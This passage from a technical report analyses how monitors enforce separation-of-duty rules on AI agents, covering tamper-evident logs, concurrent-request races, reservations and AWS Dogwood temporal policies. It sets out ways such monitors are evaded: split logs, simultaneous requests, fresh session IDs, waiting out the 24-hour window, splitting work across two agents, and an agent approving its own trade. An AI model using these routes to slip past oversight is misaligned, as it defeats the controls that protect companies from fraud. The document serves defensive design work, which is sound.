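A tree also makes it easy to prove that an event is present but not that one is absent. This matters for every "never did" rule. If a monitor asks for all events on invoice 17 and the log's operator leaves out Ana's entry, the proofs for the remaining events are still valid. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a log that returns ten records when twenty exist, and suggests three ways to deal with it:

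- The monitor can download the whole log and search it.
- Each event can go to several independent logs, so that hiding it requires all of them to cooperate.
- The log's operator can sign a statement that the answer is exhaustive, which the monitor can later use as evidence if it was not.

A tree sorted by invoice and principal, instead of by time, can prove directly that an entry is absent. If two neighbouring entries fall on either side of the place where "invoice 17, Ana" would go, the tree contains no such entry. Ana may still have entered the invoice without anyone recording it.

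An operator can also keep two logs. The monitor's copy might include a false verification by Ben, so that the payment goes through, while the auditor's copy leaves it out, so that Ben doesn't find out and complain. Each copy has valid signatures and proofs. If the monitor and the auditor each check only their own copy over time, both will find it consistent. Consistency proofs therefore protect only people who compare roots, although *Right to History* describes them as a guarantee that a log has not split in this way.

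In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, publishing the roots in one place exposed all ten split logs, while neither the chain nor the tree exposed any. Another solution is to have independent *witnesses* sign each root after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. If two signed roots for the same number of events don't match, they prove misconduct by whoever holds the signing key.

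Finally, tampering is detected only when someone checks for it. A monitor that decides from a small table of past entries may never consult the log behind it, so an administrator could change the table without touching the log. The monitor should be able to rebuild its table from the log. It should also check the entries for an invoice against the latest root before a large payment, since a nightly check could come too late to stop it.

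### Tamper-evident logs for agents

Several research groups built such logs for agents in 2026:

| System | What writes the record | Protection | Time per event (median) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | Hash chain, Merkle tree and roots on a public blockchain | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues | A checking service that the framework calls | Signed hash chain | 8.3 milliseconds | Not given |
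| Audit middleware, by Shah and Kathrotia | The agent's own framework | Hash chain | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the event | 524 bytes on average |
| Sello, by Figuera | The service that receives the call | Signed receipts in a public Merkle log | 0.45 milliseconds | 467 bytes |

The times aren't directly comparable. The AEGIS figure includes sending the call to the checking service and scanning it for attacks. Figuera used a simulated log on the same computer, so the Sello figure excludes network delay. The Flight Recorder seals a batch after every 100 events, and its slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, which the median doesn't reflect. Still, these delays are all small compared with the second or more that a model typically takes to choose its next call.

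Sello differs most from the others because the service that receives a call makes the record. Figuera argues that an agent, or the company running it, can't be relied on to report its own actions. The service should therefore sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. If Ana's agent enters invoice 17, the accounts system signs the receipt, and neither Ana nor her employer's gateway can forge one.

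This makes the record more accurate, but Sello needs changes before a monitor could use it for separation of duty. A receipt contains a hash of the call's arguments, not the arguments, so the monitor couldn't look up invoice 17 unless the accounts system added the number in an optional field. If Ana and Ben belong to different owners, neither owner can read the other's receipts, so the monitor would need access to both sets. Receipts also depend on an agent's login token, so the accounts system would need another way to report what its human users do.

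Figuera states that no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and services have little reason to do the extra work. Some related products are already on the market, including an MCP gateway from Attested Intelligence that signs a receipt for every tool call and links the receipts in a chain. The company that runs the agents also runs the gateway, so its customers and suppliers would have to trust that company. Figuera's comparison lists none of seven rival systems as having the receiving service sign, but Figuera also describes one of them, Signet, as letting an MCP server sign its responses with its own key.

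### Who should control the log

The right keeper depends on whom the company wants to guard against. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log may provide tamper evidence, but if the operator runs it within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the alternatives by asking whom a reader must trust:

| Where the latest root goes | Whom readers must trust | Where it fits |
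|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the company | The company | Internal audits, if the storage prevents overwriting |
| To the other party, with a signature | Whoever holds the signing key | Two firms that already accept each other's keys |
| To a public log or a timestamping authority | The operator of that service | Parties that agreed on the service in advance |
| To a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Disputes between parties that never agreed on anyone |

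Most invoice fraud concerns only one company, so a blockchain is rarely necessary, though it need not be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network that settles on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A company could instead email each day's root to its outside auditor. This would expose any later change to that day's events, as long as the auditor keeps the emails and someone compares them with the log.

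A cloud provider's log offers some independence too. AWS CloudTrail publishes chained files of hashes that let a customer detect changes to its log. Readers have to trust AWS, which has no stake in whether Ana's friend gets paid. But a customer's administrator with enough authority can switch the logging off, and the hashes won't reveal calls made while it is off.

Several parties may have to share the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for protecting it from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records coherent. Each of these parties can damage the history, so a company should know who does each job.

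Control of the log should also be a separate duty. Someone who can add the event "Ben verified invoice 17" can make it look as if Ben checked the invoice when he didn't, and someone who can delete "Ana entered invoice 17" can let Ana verify her own entry. Neither the owners of the agents that handle invoices nor the people who write those agents' instructions should be able to write to the log directly, change the monitor's table or sign a root.

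## Concurrent requests, lost records and reused approvals

A monitor can have a complete, tamper-evident log and still let Ana pay an invoice she entered, if she makes both requests at the same moment. Agents often send several tool calls in parallel, and a busy gateway also checks them in parallel. Suppose the company uses the object-based rule, so that nobody may take two different steps on the same invoice. Ana's agent sends `enter_invoice` and `authorise_payment` for invoice 17 together:

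| Moment | Request to enter | Request to authorise | Events for invoice 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor finds no earlier action by Ana and allows it | | None |
| 2 | | Monitor finds no earlier action by Ana and allows it | None |
| 3 | The tool enters the invoice | | None |
| 4 | | The tool pays it | None |
| 5 | Monitor records the entry | Monitor records the payment | Ana entered, Ana authorised |

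Each decision was correct given the history the monitor had read. The log is complete and accurate, but it contains a violation that the monitor allowed.

Bui, Stoller and Sharma, in *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies*, describe the same fault in a Chinese Wall. A devious user asks one server for a file on company A and another server for a file on its competitor, company B. Both servers find that the user has read nothing yet, so both grant the request. To prevent this, decisions must be *serializable*, meaning the result must be the same as if the system had handled the requests one at a time in some order.

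The trick is harder if payment also requires an earlier entry by someone else, because the system then refuses payment when the history is empty. But if Ben has already entered invoice 17, Ana can send a "correction" containing her friend's bank details at the same time as the payment request, and both will pass.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well a check prevents unsafe writes when the data can change before the write. They used a PostgreSQL database and 16 kinds of operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. None was unsafe when the database checked the condition and performed the write in a single operation, or locked the row first.

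When the changes came at random times instead, separate checks led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Such accidents may therefore be rare, but that offers little protection against fraud, because Ana can aim for the gap by sending both requests together and can try again with every new invoice.

### Check, reserve, act, record

The monitor has to check a request and record it in one step. But a tool call can take seconds and may fail, so at that point the monitor can record only an intention, or *reservation*. The full procedure is:

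1. Lock the history of the invoice, so that no other request about it can go through a check at the same time.
2. Check the rule against the completed events and the open reservations.
3. If the request breaks the rule, release the lock and refuse.
4. Otherwise, write a reservation with the principal, action, invoice and a unique request number, then release the lock.
5. Run the tool.
6. Lock the history again and record the outcome. If the tool succeeded, turn the reservation into a completed event. If the tool certainly changed nothing, cancel the reservation. If the outcome is unclear, leave the reservation open. Then release the lock.

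(Ammann and Sandhu's paired commands to begin and complete a step follow the same pattern.)

Now only one of Ana's two requests can succeed. If the entry reaches the lock first, the monitor finds the reservation "Ana, enter, 17" when it checks the payment, and refuses the payment. If the payment comes first, the monitor refuses the entry. Requests about invoice 18 don't wait for this lock, because that invoice has its own.

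The monitor could instead hold one lock from the check until the tool has finished. This is simpler, but every other request about the invoice would wait for the tool. If the monitor crashed, the lock would also disappear, leaving no record of a call that might have gone through.

#### What to lock

Locking an invoice is enough to enforce a rule about that invoice alone, but a rule that covers several objects needs a wider lock. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of two transfers from different accounts that draw on the same team budget. Locking the accounts would not help, because the transfers have no account in common. In a test with 256 simultaneous operations and a budget for 50 transfers, ordinary checks let through about 80, while checks that coordinated access to the budget let through exactly 50. Likewise, to limit how many of each other's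 cheques Tom and Harry may issue in a month, the monitor has to lock the count for that pair as well as the voucher.

A lock also works only if every program that can change the relevant data uses it. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that a program may delete a file only if no other record refers to it. When they added a reference during a deletion, checking for references without a shared lock failed in all 100 trials. When both programs had to take the same lock, no trial failed, and the median time for a deletion with no competing request rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the accounts office, the screen that human officers use must therefore take the same lock as the gateway.

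If it can't, the gateway's decision may be out of date by the time the payment reaches the accounts system. Zheng and colleagues tested this too, by checking authorisation in one system and making the change in another. When somebody withdrew the authorisation in between, the change still went through, which made 9.1% of all writes in the test unsafe. They suggest that the system making the change should validate the decision itself. For example, the gateway could attach a signed decision to Cho's payment, and the accounts system could pay only if the decision still applied to the invoice.

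A large company may run the monitor on several servers. Bui and colleagues give each object a single coordinator, which detects conflicts over it. Their system gives each request a timestamp instead of locking the object. A request must restart if it is about to change a value that a request with a later timestamp has already read. This suits a purchasing department, where two requests rarely concern the same invoice at the same time.

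#### Explaining a refusal

A refusal caused by an open reservation may be temporary. If Ana's entry fails, she may be allowed to authorise the invoice, provided someone else enters it. The monitor should therefore report to the agent which condition failed and why.

Zheng and colleagues tested how four small language models responded after the system blocked an action that a change in the data had made unsafe. When the models were told only that the data had changed and given a possibly outdated copy, they tried again in 48.2% of cases. They did so in 26.6% of cases when the copy was current, and in 1.6% when the notice also included the failed condition and the value found. The system would have blocked the repeated attempts too, so a clear notice reduces pointless requests, but safety doesn't depend on it.

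### If the process stops midway

Suppose the monitor's process crashes while it is handling a request. What it has to do on restarting depends on how far it had got:

| Process stops | Record of the request | Invoice | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the reservation | None | Unchanged | Nothing, because the agent can ask again |
| After the reservation, before the tool runs | Open reservation | Unchanged | Cancel the reservation |
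| After the tool starts, before the monitor records the outcome | Open reservation | Possibly changed | Find out, then record the outcome |
| After it records the outcome | Completed event or cancellation | As recorded | Nothing |

The monitor's own records are the same in the two middle rows, so the monitor must check in the accounts system whether the request with that number was carried out. The accounts system must therefore store the request number together with the change.

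The number also prevents double payment, because if the monitor sends the same request again, the accounts system can recognise the number and return the earlier result. Programmers call a number used this way an *idempotency key*. A delayed call could still arrive just after the accounts system has reported it as not received. When the accounts system reports this, it should also cancel the number, so that it will reject the call if it arrives later.

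Letting reservations expire after, say, an hour would be dangerous. If Ana's entry went through but the monitor never recorded the result, the expiry would remove the only evidence of it, and she could then pay the invoice. An open reservation may delay honest work, but someone who has had no part in the invoice can examine it and clear the reservation.

Simpler designs can leave the history wrong after a crash. If the monitor writes nothing until the tool has finished, Ana's entry can be missing. If it records success in advance, the history can include a verification by Ben that never happened.

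Many agent frameworks recover from a crash by returning the agent to a saved checkpoint. *Atomix* (2026) points out that this restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo an email, a booking or a change in a remote system. Recovery must therefore never roll back the monitor's history along with the agent. Otherwise the record of Ana's entry would disappear while the entry itself stayed in the accounts.

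*Cordon* (2026) holds back a task's external effects until it has validated the whole task. A crash before that point is harmless because no payment has left the company. But once the system starts to release a payment, it can still crash before the bank confirms that it received the instruction, so it needs request numbers as well.

### Counting requests or responses

A correct lock doesn't help if the rule counts the wrong events. AWS pointed out such a trap when it released Dogwood, its language for rules about past tool calls. In the example, as reported in InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 under a limit of $5,000, and all three arrive before any has finished. The result depends on whether the rule adds up *responses*, which the gateway records when a tool succeeds, or *requests*, which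 it records when it authorises a call:

| Transfer | Total if the rule counts responses | Decision | Total if it counts requests, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The rule that counts responses lets $6,000 leave the account. This would happen even if the monitor checked the transfers one at a time, because none of them would have produced a response when the monitor checked them.

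Counting requests can be too strict. Suppose the bank rejects the first transfer and the second succeeds. Only $2,000 has left the account, but the rule still blocks the third because the requests would total $6,000.

Subtracting failures from the total would fix this only if the monitor matches each failure to its own request. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an error event can mean that the tool failed or that the policy engine refused the call, whereas a request event means that the engine authorised it. If a rule subtracted all errors from all requests, an agent could ask for a $10,000 transfer, be refused, and have its remaining allowance rise by $10,000. Reservations avoid this problem because the monitor cancels only the reservation for the failed call.

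#### What a separation rule should count

A separation rule may have to count an unfinished action as a reason to refuse one request but not as a reason to allow another. If Ana asks to authorise an invoice she is still entering, the unfinished entry should count against her. Ben's unfinished verification should not yet count towards allowing Cho to pay the invoice, because the verification may fail.

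Let S be the set of successful actions and R the set of open requests, including any with an unclear outcome. A suitable rule for payment is that p may authorise invoice i exactly when

(p, enter, i) ∉ S ∪ R, and (q, verify, i) ∈ S for some q ≠ p

The same reasoning covers other kinds of condition:

| Condition | What to count | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The requester has not done something | Open requests and successes | Counting only successes lets simultaneous requests through |
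| Someone else has done something | Successes | Counting requests would accept a verification that failed |
| A total stays within a limit | Open requests and successes | Counting only successes lets simultaneous transfers through |
| Nobody has edited the invoice since its verification | Open and successful edits, but only a successful verification | A payment could go through while the price is changing |

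For the last condition, the monitor must also refuse any edit while a payment is open. Otherwise Ana could change the bank details after the monitor approved Cho's payment but before the accounts system made it.

The rule has to check a call's result as well as whether the call succeeded. If Ben calls `verify_invoice` and reports that the goods never came, the tool has worked properly and produced a response, but the result is unfavourable. In an example about selling shares, AWS's *Temporal policies* requires a response from the approval tool in which `approved` is true.

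AWS matches on requests when two actions must exclude each other. Its example needs two rules because each rule blocks only one order. For the invoice, one rule would stop Ana from authorising it after she had asked to enter it, and the other would cover the reverse order. These rules count failed requests too, so if Ana's entry failed, she still couldn't authorise the invoice until the rule's time window had passed.

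Matching on requests causes a different problem when a rule limits repeats of the same action. AWS includes the current request in the history that the rule examines, so a rule against making a transfer within a minute of an earlier transfer request would match the new request itself and refuse every transfer. AWS's example avoids this by matching on responses, but as written it would allow two transfers that arrive together, because neither has finished. The reservation procedure avoids both faults because the monitor checks each request before adding it to the history, then counts it against later requests.

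AWS records a response shortly after the call completes, and advises agents to wait for that response before sending a request that relies on it. An agent that sends a verification and a payment together may have the payment refused, even when both would have been allowed in sequence. This delays the payment but doesn't allow a forbidden one.

### Records lost on the way to the log

The monitor can decide correctly and still lose its record of the decision. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found this in a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor rechecks the approval and carries out the action, and an auditor regularly reviews the log, which Jing calls the ledger. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules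 or the ledger.

Jing worked alone and ran all the experiments on one Windows computer, so error rates may differ on other systems. The design separates programs rather than accountable parties, and Jing did not study agents that collude. The results are better evidence of how such a system can fail than of how well it prevents fraud.

In the main tests, which handled one action at a time, the ledger recorded every step. When several processes wrote to it at once, records disappeared:

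| Processes writing at once | Records lost before the repair | Records lost after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix was to lock the file, write each record in one piece and wait until the disk had stored it. Jing repeated the test five times for each number of processes and found no further losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Losses on the original scale would make separation of duty unreliable. If each of an invoice's three events independently had a 31.32% chance of being lost, only about a third of invoices would have a full history (0.6868³ ≈ 0.32).

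Some records reached the file damaged, and the software that read the ledger skipped them without warning. Jing therefore recommends counting unreadable lines separately. An invoice monitor should also stop approving payments until someone repairs the damage, because the unreadable line could be the one that bars Ana.

#### Finding an old record

Jing's system originally read through the whole ledger to find a record. After Jing changed it to read backwards from the end and stop at the first match, look-ups in a ledger of 50,000 lines became faster:

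| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 163.83 milliseconds | 0.83 milliseconds |
| Oldest | 676 milliseconds | 228 milliseconds |

Searching backward helps when the record exists and is recent, as with a new approval. It helps much less with the rule that Ana must not have entered the invoice, because an honest payment has no such record and the search has to continue to the first line. This would take roughly as long as finding the oldest record, and longer as the ledger grew. A table sorted by invoice, like table E for the invoice rule, avoids this search. Jing likewise recommends indexing the ledger or dividing it into parts, and estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two.

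### Approvals for exact content, used once

Jing's first version tied an approval to a description of the intended action. But the file the executor was going to run could change after the gate approved it, and the approval would still be valid. The repaired version stores a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, which the gate and the executor both recalculate before anything runs. With the executor's check added, the system blocked 90.3% of altered or misused approvals, up from 61.3%.

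A later version still allowed approvals to be reused, blocking only 77.8% of attempts. After Jing made every approval valid for a single use, it blocked all of them. The fault was easy to miss because each reused approval looked normal in the results, and it showed up only when a test used the same approval twice. The executor itself now records the use, so a failure in a later step can't leave the approval available.

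Suppose Ben verifies invoice 17 for $900, payable to Acme. His approval should contain a fingerprint of the invoice number, amount, supplier and bank account, and `authorise_payment` should work only if the fingerprint still matches. If Ana changes the bank account, Ben has to verify the invoice again. The monitor should mark the approval as used when it writes the reservation for the payment, while it holds the lock. If it waited until the payment had gone through, two simultaneous payments could use the same approval.

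If the payment has definitely failed, the monitor can make the approval available again when it cancels the reservation. If the outcome is unclear, the approval must stay unavailable.

The company has to decide which content to include in the fingerprint. Zheng and colleagues compared a check that refused an action after any change to the version number with one that checked only listed conditions. The version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a change, while the list of conditions blocked none. But when the researchers added five dangers that nobody had listed, the version check stopped three and the list of conditions stopped none. For an invoice, a fingerprint of the payment details would let a clerk add a comment without cancelling Ben's approval. For very large payments, the company might require a new approval after any change.

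The gateway should supply the version number or fingerprint from its own records rather than take it from the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, 43.7% of the proposals from one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one the model had been given. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the check accepted an action based on old data. This made 14.7% of the model's decisions unsafe. None were unsafe when the software used the number it had recorded itself.

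Jing's controls also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate, ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The original figure was 20.4%, but Jing found that five of the eleven refusals came from a mistake in the simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%.

The gate did not wrongly refuse any of these tasks. The six refusals occurred because the gate allowed work in both the agent's workspace and a temporary folder, but the operating system's restrictions allowed writing only in the current working folder. A company would have the same problem if its gateway treated Cho as a supervisor but its accounts system still listed her as a clerk. Her payment would pass the separation-of-duty check, and then the accounts system would reject it, so both systems should get users' roles from the same source.

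## Temporal policies in Amazon's agent gateway

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about what an agent has already done. The gateway in Bedrock AgentCore can enforce these rules, which AWS calls *temporal policies*. AWS's earlier policy checks, generally available since March, evaluated each request on its own. Companies can now buy a monitor that checks an agent's past actions, so it is worth testing whether the invoice rule can be written in Dogwood.

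Dogwood extends Cedar, AWS's older language for access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action based only on the current request, while a Dogwood rule can also depend on past events. In both languages, the gateway allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

### How the gateway checks a request

Suppose Ana asks to authorise invoice 17. Eichenberger, Trucksaess and Gordon (2026), in *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describe how the gateway decides, and AWS's documentation adds how it records the events:

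1. The gateway authenticates Ana and reads a *session ID*, a label that she sends with every request. Her identity and the label together select one history.
2. The policy engine retrieves the events in that history that the rules refer to.
3. It tests each rule against the request and those events.
4. If the rules allow the request, the engine records a *request* event and the gateway passes the call to the tool.
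5. The engine then records the outcome as a *response* or *error* event.

The engine authorises requests one at a time within each session. If Ana sends an entry and a payment for invoice 17 at the same time, using the same session ID, the request event for the first one checked will already be in the session's history when the engine checks the other.

Dogwood has four main ways to refer to the past:

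| Operator | Meaning | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h` A | A happened in the last hour | ◆[0, 1h] A |
| A `since within 1h` B | B happened in the last hour, and A has been true ever since | A S[0, 1h] B |
| `count` | The number of matching events | An added calculation |
| `sum` | The total of one field over the matching events | An added calculation |

According to InfoQ, these are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which EnfGuard also uses. Dogwood evaluates the temporal condition against the history and adds the result to the request as an extra field. Cedar then decides the request as it would any other.

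The operators can express most of the rules discussed so far. For example, AWS shows how to make an approval valid for a single transfer by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval. A company could write "nobody has edited the invoice since someone verified it" in the same way.

### The invoice rule in Dogwood

The invoice rule has two halves. Whoever authorises an invoice must never have entered it, and someone else must have. Following AWS's pattern for actions that exclude each other, the first half becomes:

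```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___authorise_payment",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
      AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___enter_invoice"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
      }
};
```

The last condition compares the invoice number in the old event with the number in the new request. If Ana enters invoice 17 and then tries to authorise it in the same session, the gateway refuses, but she can still authorise invoice 18. The rule doesn't need to mention Ana, because the history contains only her events.

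If `enter_invoice` assigns the invoice number, the request event lacks that number, so the rule has to match responses instead. The engine may then let Ana pay an invoice she entered, if she requests the payment before the engine has recorded the response to her entry.

For the second half, the company could permit a payment only when the history contains a successful entry:

```
permit (
    principal,
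    action == AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___authorise_payment",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
      AgentCore::Action::"Accounts___enter_invoice"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id
      }
};
```

This fails because of how AWS divides the history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that two callers who send the same session ID still get separate sessions. Let H(p, s) be the history for caller p and session ID s. When p asks to authorise invoice i, the two rules together require:

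(p, enter, i) ∉ H(p, s), and (q, enter, i) ∈ H(p, s) for some q

But every event in H(p, s) belongs to p, so q can only be p, and the two conditions contradict each other. If Ben enters invoice 17, his entry goes into his history, so the gateway refuses to let Cho pay it. With both rules in force, nobody can pay an invoice.

The second rule is worse on its own. It refuses Cho, who had nothing to do with the entry, and allows Ben, who made it. The rule would seem to work if a company tested it with a single user.

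Turning off authentication doesn't help. The gateway then has no caller to attach a session to, so everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history. Ben's entry counts when Cho asks to pay, but the gateway can't distinguish Ben from Cho. The first rule would stop everyone from paying once anyone had entered the invoice, and without that rule Ben could pay an invoice he entered himself. AWS describes temporal policies on a gateway without authentication as advisory only.

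Rules that require several approvers have the same problem. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not distinct principals, so a rule requiring two approvals would accept two from Cho. InfoQ lists another Dogwood operator, `count_distinct_within`, which counts distinct values, but it could never count two approvers in an authenticated session because the session has only one caller.

Eichenberger and colleagues include an example of human approval, in which a bank's agent may not make a trade above $25,000 until a financial adviser has approved it. The adviser is also the user for whom the agent is trading, so the approval protects the adviser from the agent's mistakes but doesn't bring in a second accountable party. The rule also checks only for a call to `approve_trade` with the status "approved". If the agent can make that call itself, its own approval will satisfy the rule.

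### Whose history it is when several agents act for one user

Suppose Maria asks one agent to enter invoice 17 and another to authorise it. If both agents run on Runtime, AWS's hosting service, and her requests reach them through the gateway, AWS sends a signed token with each request. The token contains the session ID and identifies Maria as the original caller, so when either agent calls a tool, the gateway looks up Maria's history.

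This is the right choice for separation of duty, which should apply to the person directing the work. But it depends on how the agents connect:

| How the two agents reach the gateway | History used for the payment | Result under the first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Through Runtime for Maria, with one session ID | Maria's, including the entry | Refuse |
| Through Runtime for Maria, with a new session ID for the payment | A new, empty one for Maria | Allow |
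| Directly, each with its own credential | The second agent's, without the entry | Allow |
| Through an unauthenticated gateway, with one session ID | Everyone's under that ID | Refuse, but it would refuse Cho too |

(The table assumes that another rule generally permits payments.)

Each event also has a field called `eventPrincipal`. AWS defines it as the principal that made the recorded request, but it is unclear whether that would be Maria or her agent in the first row. If it is the agent, a ban that required the same `eventPrincipal` for both steps would miss the conflict between Maria's two agents, so the company should leave the field out of the ban.

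The signed token also lists the AWS services that the request has passed through, but AWS's event format has no field for that list. A rule therefore can't require two of Maria's agents to check each other's work, even when the aim is to catch errors.

When an agent connects directly, its login token determines how histories are separated. In AWS's example of a shared application, the token's `sub` field identifies the user, and each user gets a separate history. In the token layout described earlier, `sub` identifies the agent instead. A company that copied that layout would probably get one history per agent, so Maria could avoid the ban by using two agents.

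The meaning of "principal" may change again, because in December AWS previewed IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent its own identity. It isn't yet clear how these identities will relate to customers' existing roles, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. Recording the agent as well as Maria would make the history more useful, but recording the agent instead of her would make the ban easier to evade.

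### How an entry drops out of the history

The ban on paying one's own invoice works only while the entry remains in the history. The entry can disappear in several ways, and the person the rule is meant to stop controls some of them.

#### Starting a new session

The caller chooses the session ID. If Ana enters invoice 17 under one ID and pays it under another, the engine checks only the second session's history, which is empty, and allows the payment. AWS warns of this problem for limits on the number of transfers, and advises customers not to rely on such limits against a caller who controls the ID.

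The danger is smaller when a company's own application chooses the ID and the agent runs on Runtime, because the ID is then inside the signed token, which the agent can't alter. An agent manipulated by text hidden in an invoice can't reset its history, though whoever controls the application still can.

AWS's sources conflict on what happens when a request has no session ID. Eichenberger and colleagues state that the gateway generates one, which would let Ana get an empty history by leaving the ID out. According to AWS's documentation, the gateway never generates an ID, and the request fails if the engine has any temporal policy. The documentation is the better guide, and the behavior it describes is safer, but Ana could still make up a new ID.

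#### Waiting for a day

A temporal condition can look back at most 24 hours, and AWS deletes older events. A session also expires after 24 hours without activity. If Ana enters invoice 17 at 10:02 on Monday, she can pay it at 10:03 on Tuesday.

A rule that requires an entry by someone else would create extra work for the many businesses that pay suppliers 30 days after receiving an invoice, because someone would have to enter each invoice again on the day of payment.

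#### Changing any temporal policy

When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends all the engine's active temporal sessions. The next request in an old session fails, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS does this because events recorded under the old rules may not match the new rules.

That avoids decisions based on inconsistent data, but it also discards the fact that Ana entered invoice 17, which remains true whatever the current rules are. An administrator who wanted to help her could edit an unrelated temporal policy, and she could then pay the invoice in a new session. The company should therefore treat changing the rules as a separate, sensitive duty. It could also change them only when no invoices are partway through processing, although a busy office may never have such a moment.

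#### Using another gateway or account

Every temporal condition must include `eventResource: resource`, which limits it to events at the same gateway as the current request. If the purchasing department enters invoices through one gateway and the finance department pays them through another, Ana's entry won't trigger the ban, even if the two gateways share a session ID.

Sessions also don't extend across AWS accounts or regions. Companies often keep sensitive systems in separate accounts so that one administrator can't control them all, but this makes separation of duty harder to enforce, because a rule in the payment account has no access to events in the purchasing account. If requests pass through other software, such as another supplier's gateway, the company must also write code to forward the signed token.

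#### Running out of rules

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators in each. (Eichenberger and colleagues mention a price that covers the first 100 policies, so the quota may have changed.) The ban needs only one policy with one operator. The object-based rule for three steps needs three policies with two operators each, since each step must check for the other two. One engine can therefore hold the policies for eight such tasks, which is enough for a purchasing department but could be too few for a large company that puts all its agents behind one engine.

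### Checking the rules before they take effect

Contradictory rules like the two above are easy to write and hard to notice. AWS argues that central rules work at scale only if they are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Cedar makes this possible because software can analyse its rules. For example, a program can always determine whether a new version of the rules allows something that the old version refused. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of analysis as one reason why Nvidia is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents.

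Temporal conditions don't support this analysis. InfoQ reports that AWS therefore made Dogwood a separate language instead of adding the conditions to Cedar. A company can run a temporal policy in log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided, but this tests only the sequences of calls that happen during the trial.

The examples by Eichenberger and colleagues contain the kind of mistake an automatic check could catch. Their last rule is meant to stop an agent from trading once its adviser has been away for 15 minutes, but as printed it permits trades *unless* the adviser has interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes. Several other requirements are written as separate "permit" rules for the same trading tool. Since one applicable permit is enough to allow a trade, an agent that satisfied the rule on client profiles could trade on an old price. To make every condition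 hold, a company would need to write them as "forbid" rules or combine them in one permit.

AWS may be restoring some of the lost analysis with Greenlight, a tool that uses mathematical logic to check rules for agents, which it launched in preview on 1 December. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight flags conflicting rules and shows customers which recorded calls a proposed change would block. Greenlight can then send the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that a customer will need to test each rule only once.

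In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that Greenlight checks every order in which an agent could call its tools to see whether any breaks a rule. The rules may depend on what has already happened in the task. This kind of analysis suits such rules, though it isn't yet clear how much of Dogwood it covers.

Dickson also lists limits that matter for separation of duty. The proof assumes that tools accurately report what they did. Greenlight has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or tool call supplies it. It checks permissions for the gateway that the customer names but doesn't check whether the agent can reach another. Support for multi-agent systems is only planned. So a proof that Ana's agent can't both enter and pay the same invoice wouldn't rule out Maria using two agents to do both.

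### A history for each invoice

Other systems that read past actions divide their histories differently. BPFence, the Linux tool described earlier, keeps one history per process in its example of a stolen login key, so it doesn't combine the actions of different principals or of separate runs. EnfGuard has no built-in boundary between callers or sessions and applies its formulas to whatever stream of events it receives. If that stream contains all the events on invoice 17, a formula can compare Ana's entry on Monday with Cho's payment on Wednesday. However, someone has to supply a complete stream with reliable names.

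Dogwood's underlying logic could express the same comparison, so the obstacle is AWS's choice of which events to put in each history. For a limit on one user's spending, separate histories are sensible, because one customer's transfers shouldn't use up another's allowance. Separation of duty needs a history organised by object. For AWS's gateway, this would mean several changes:

- The gateway would choose the history from the invoice number in the request, so that Ana couldn't choose an empty one.
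- The history would include every caller's events on that invoice, each with an authenticated name.
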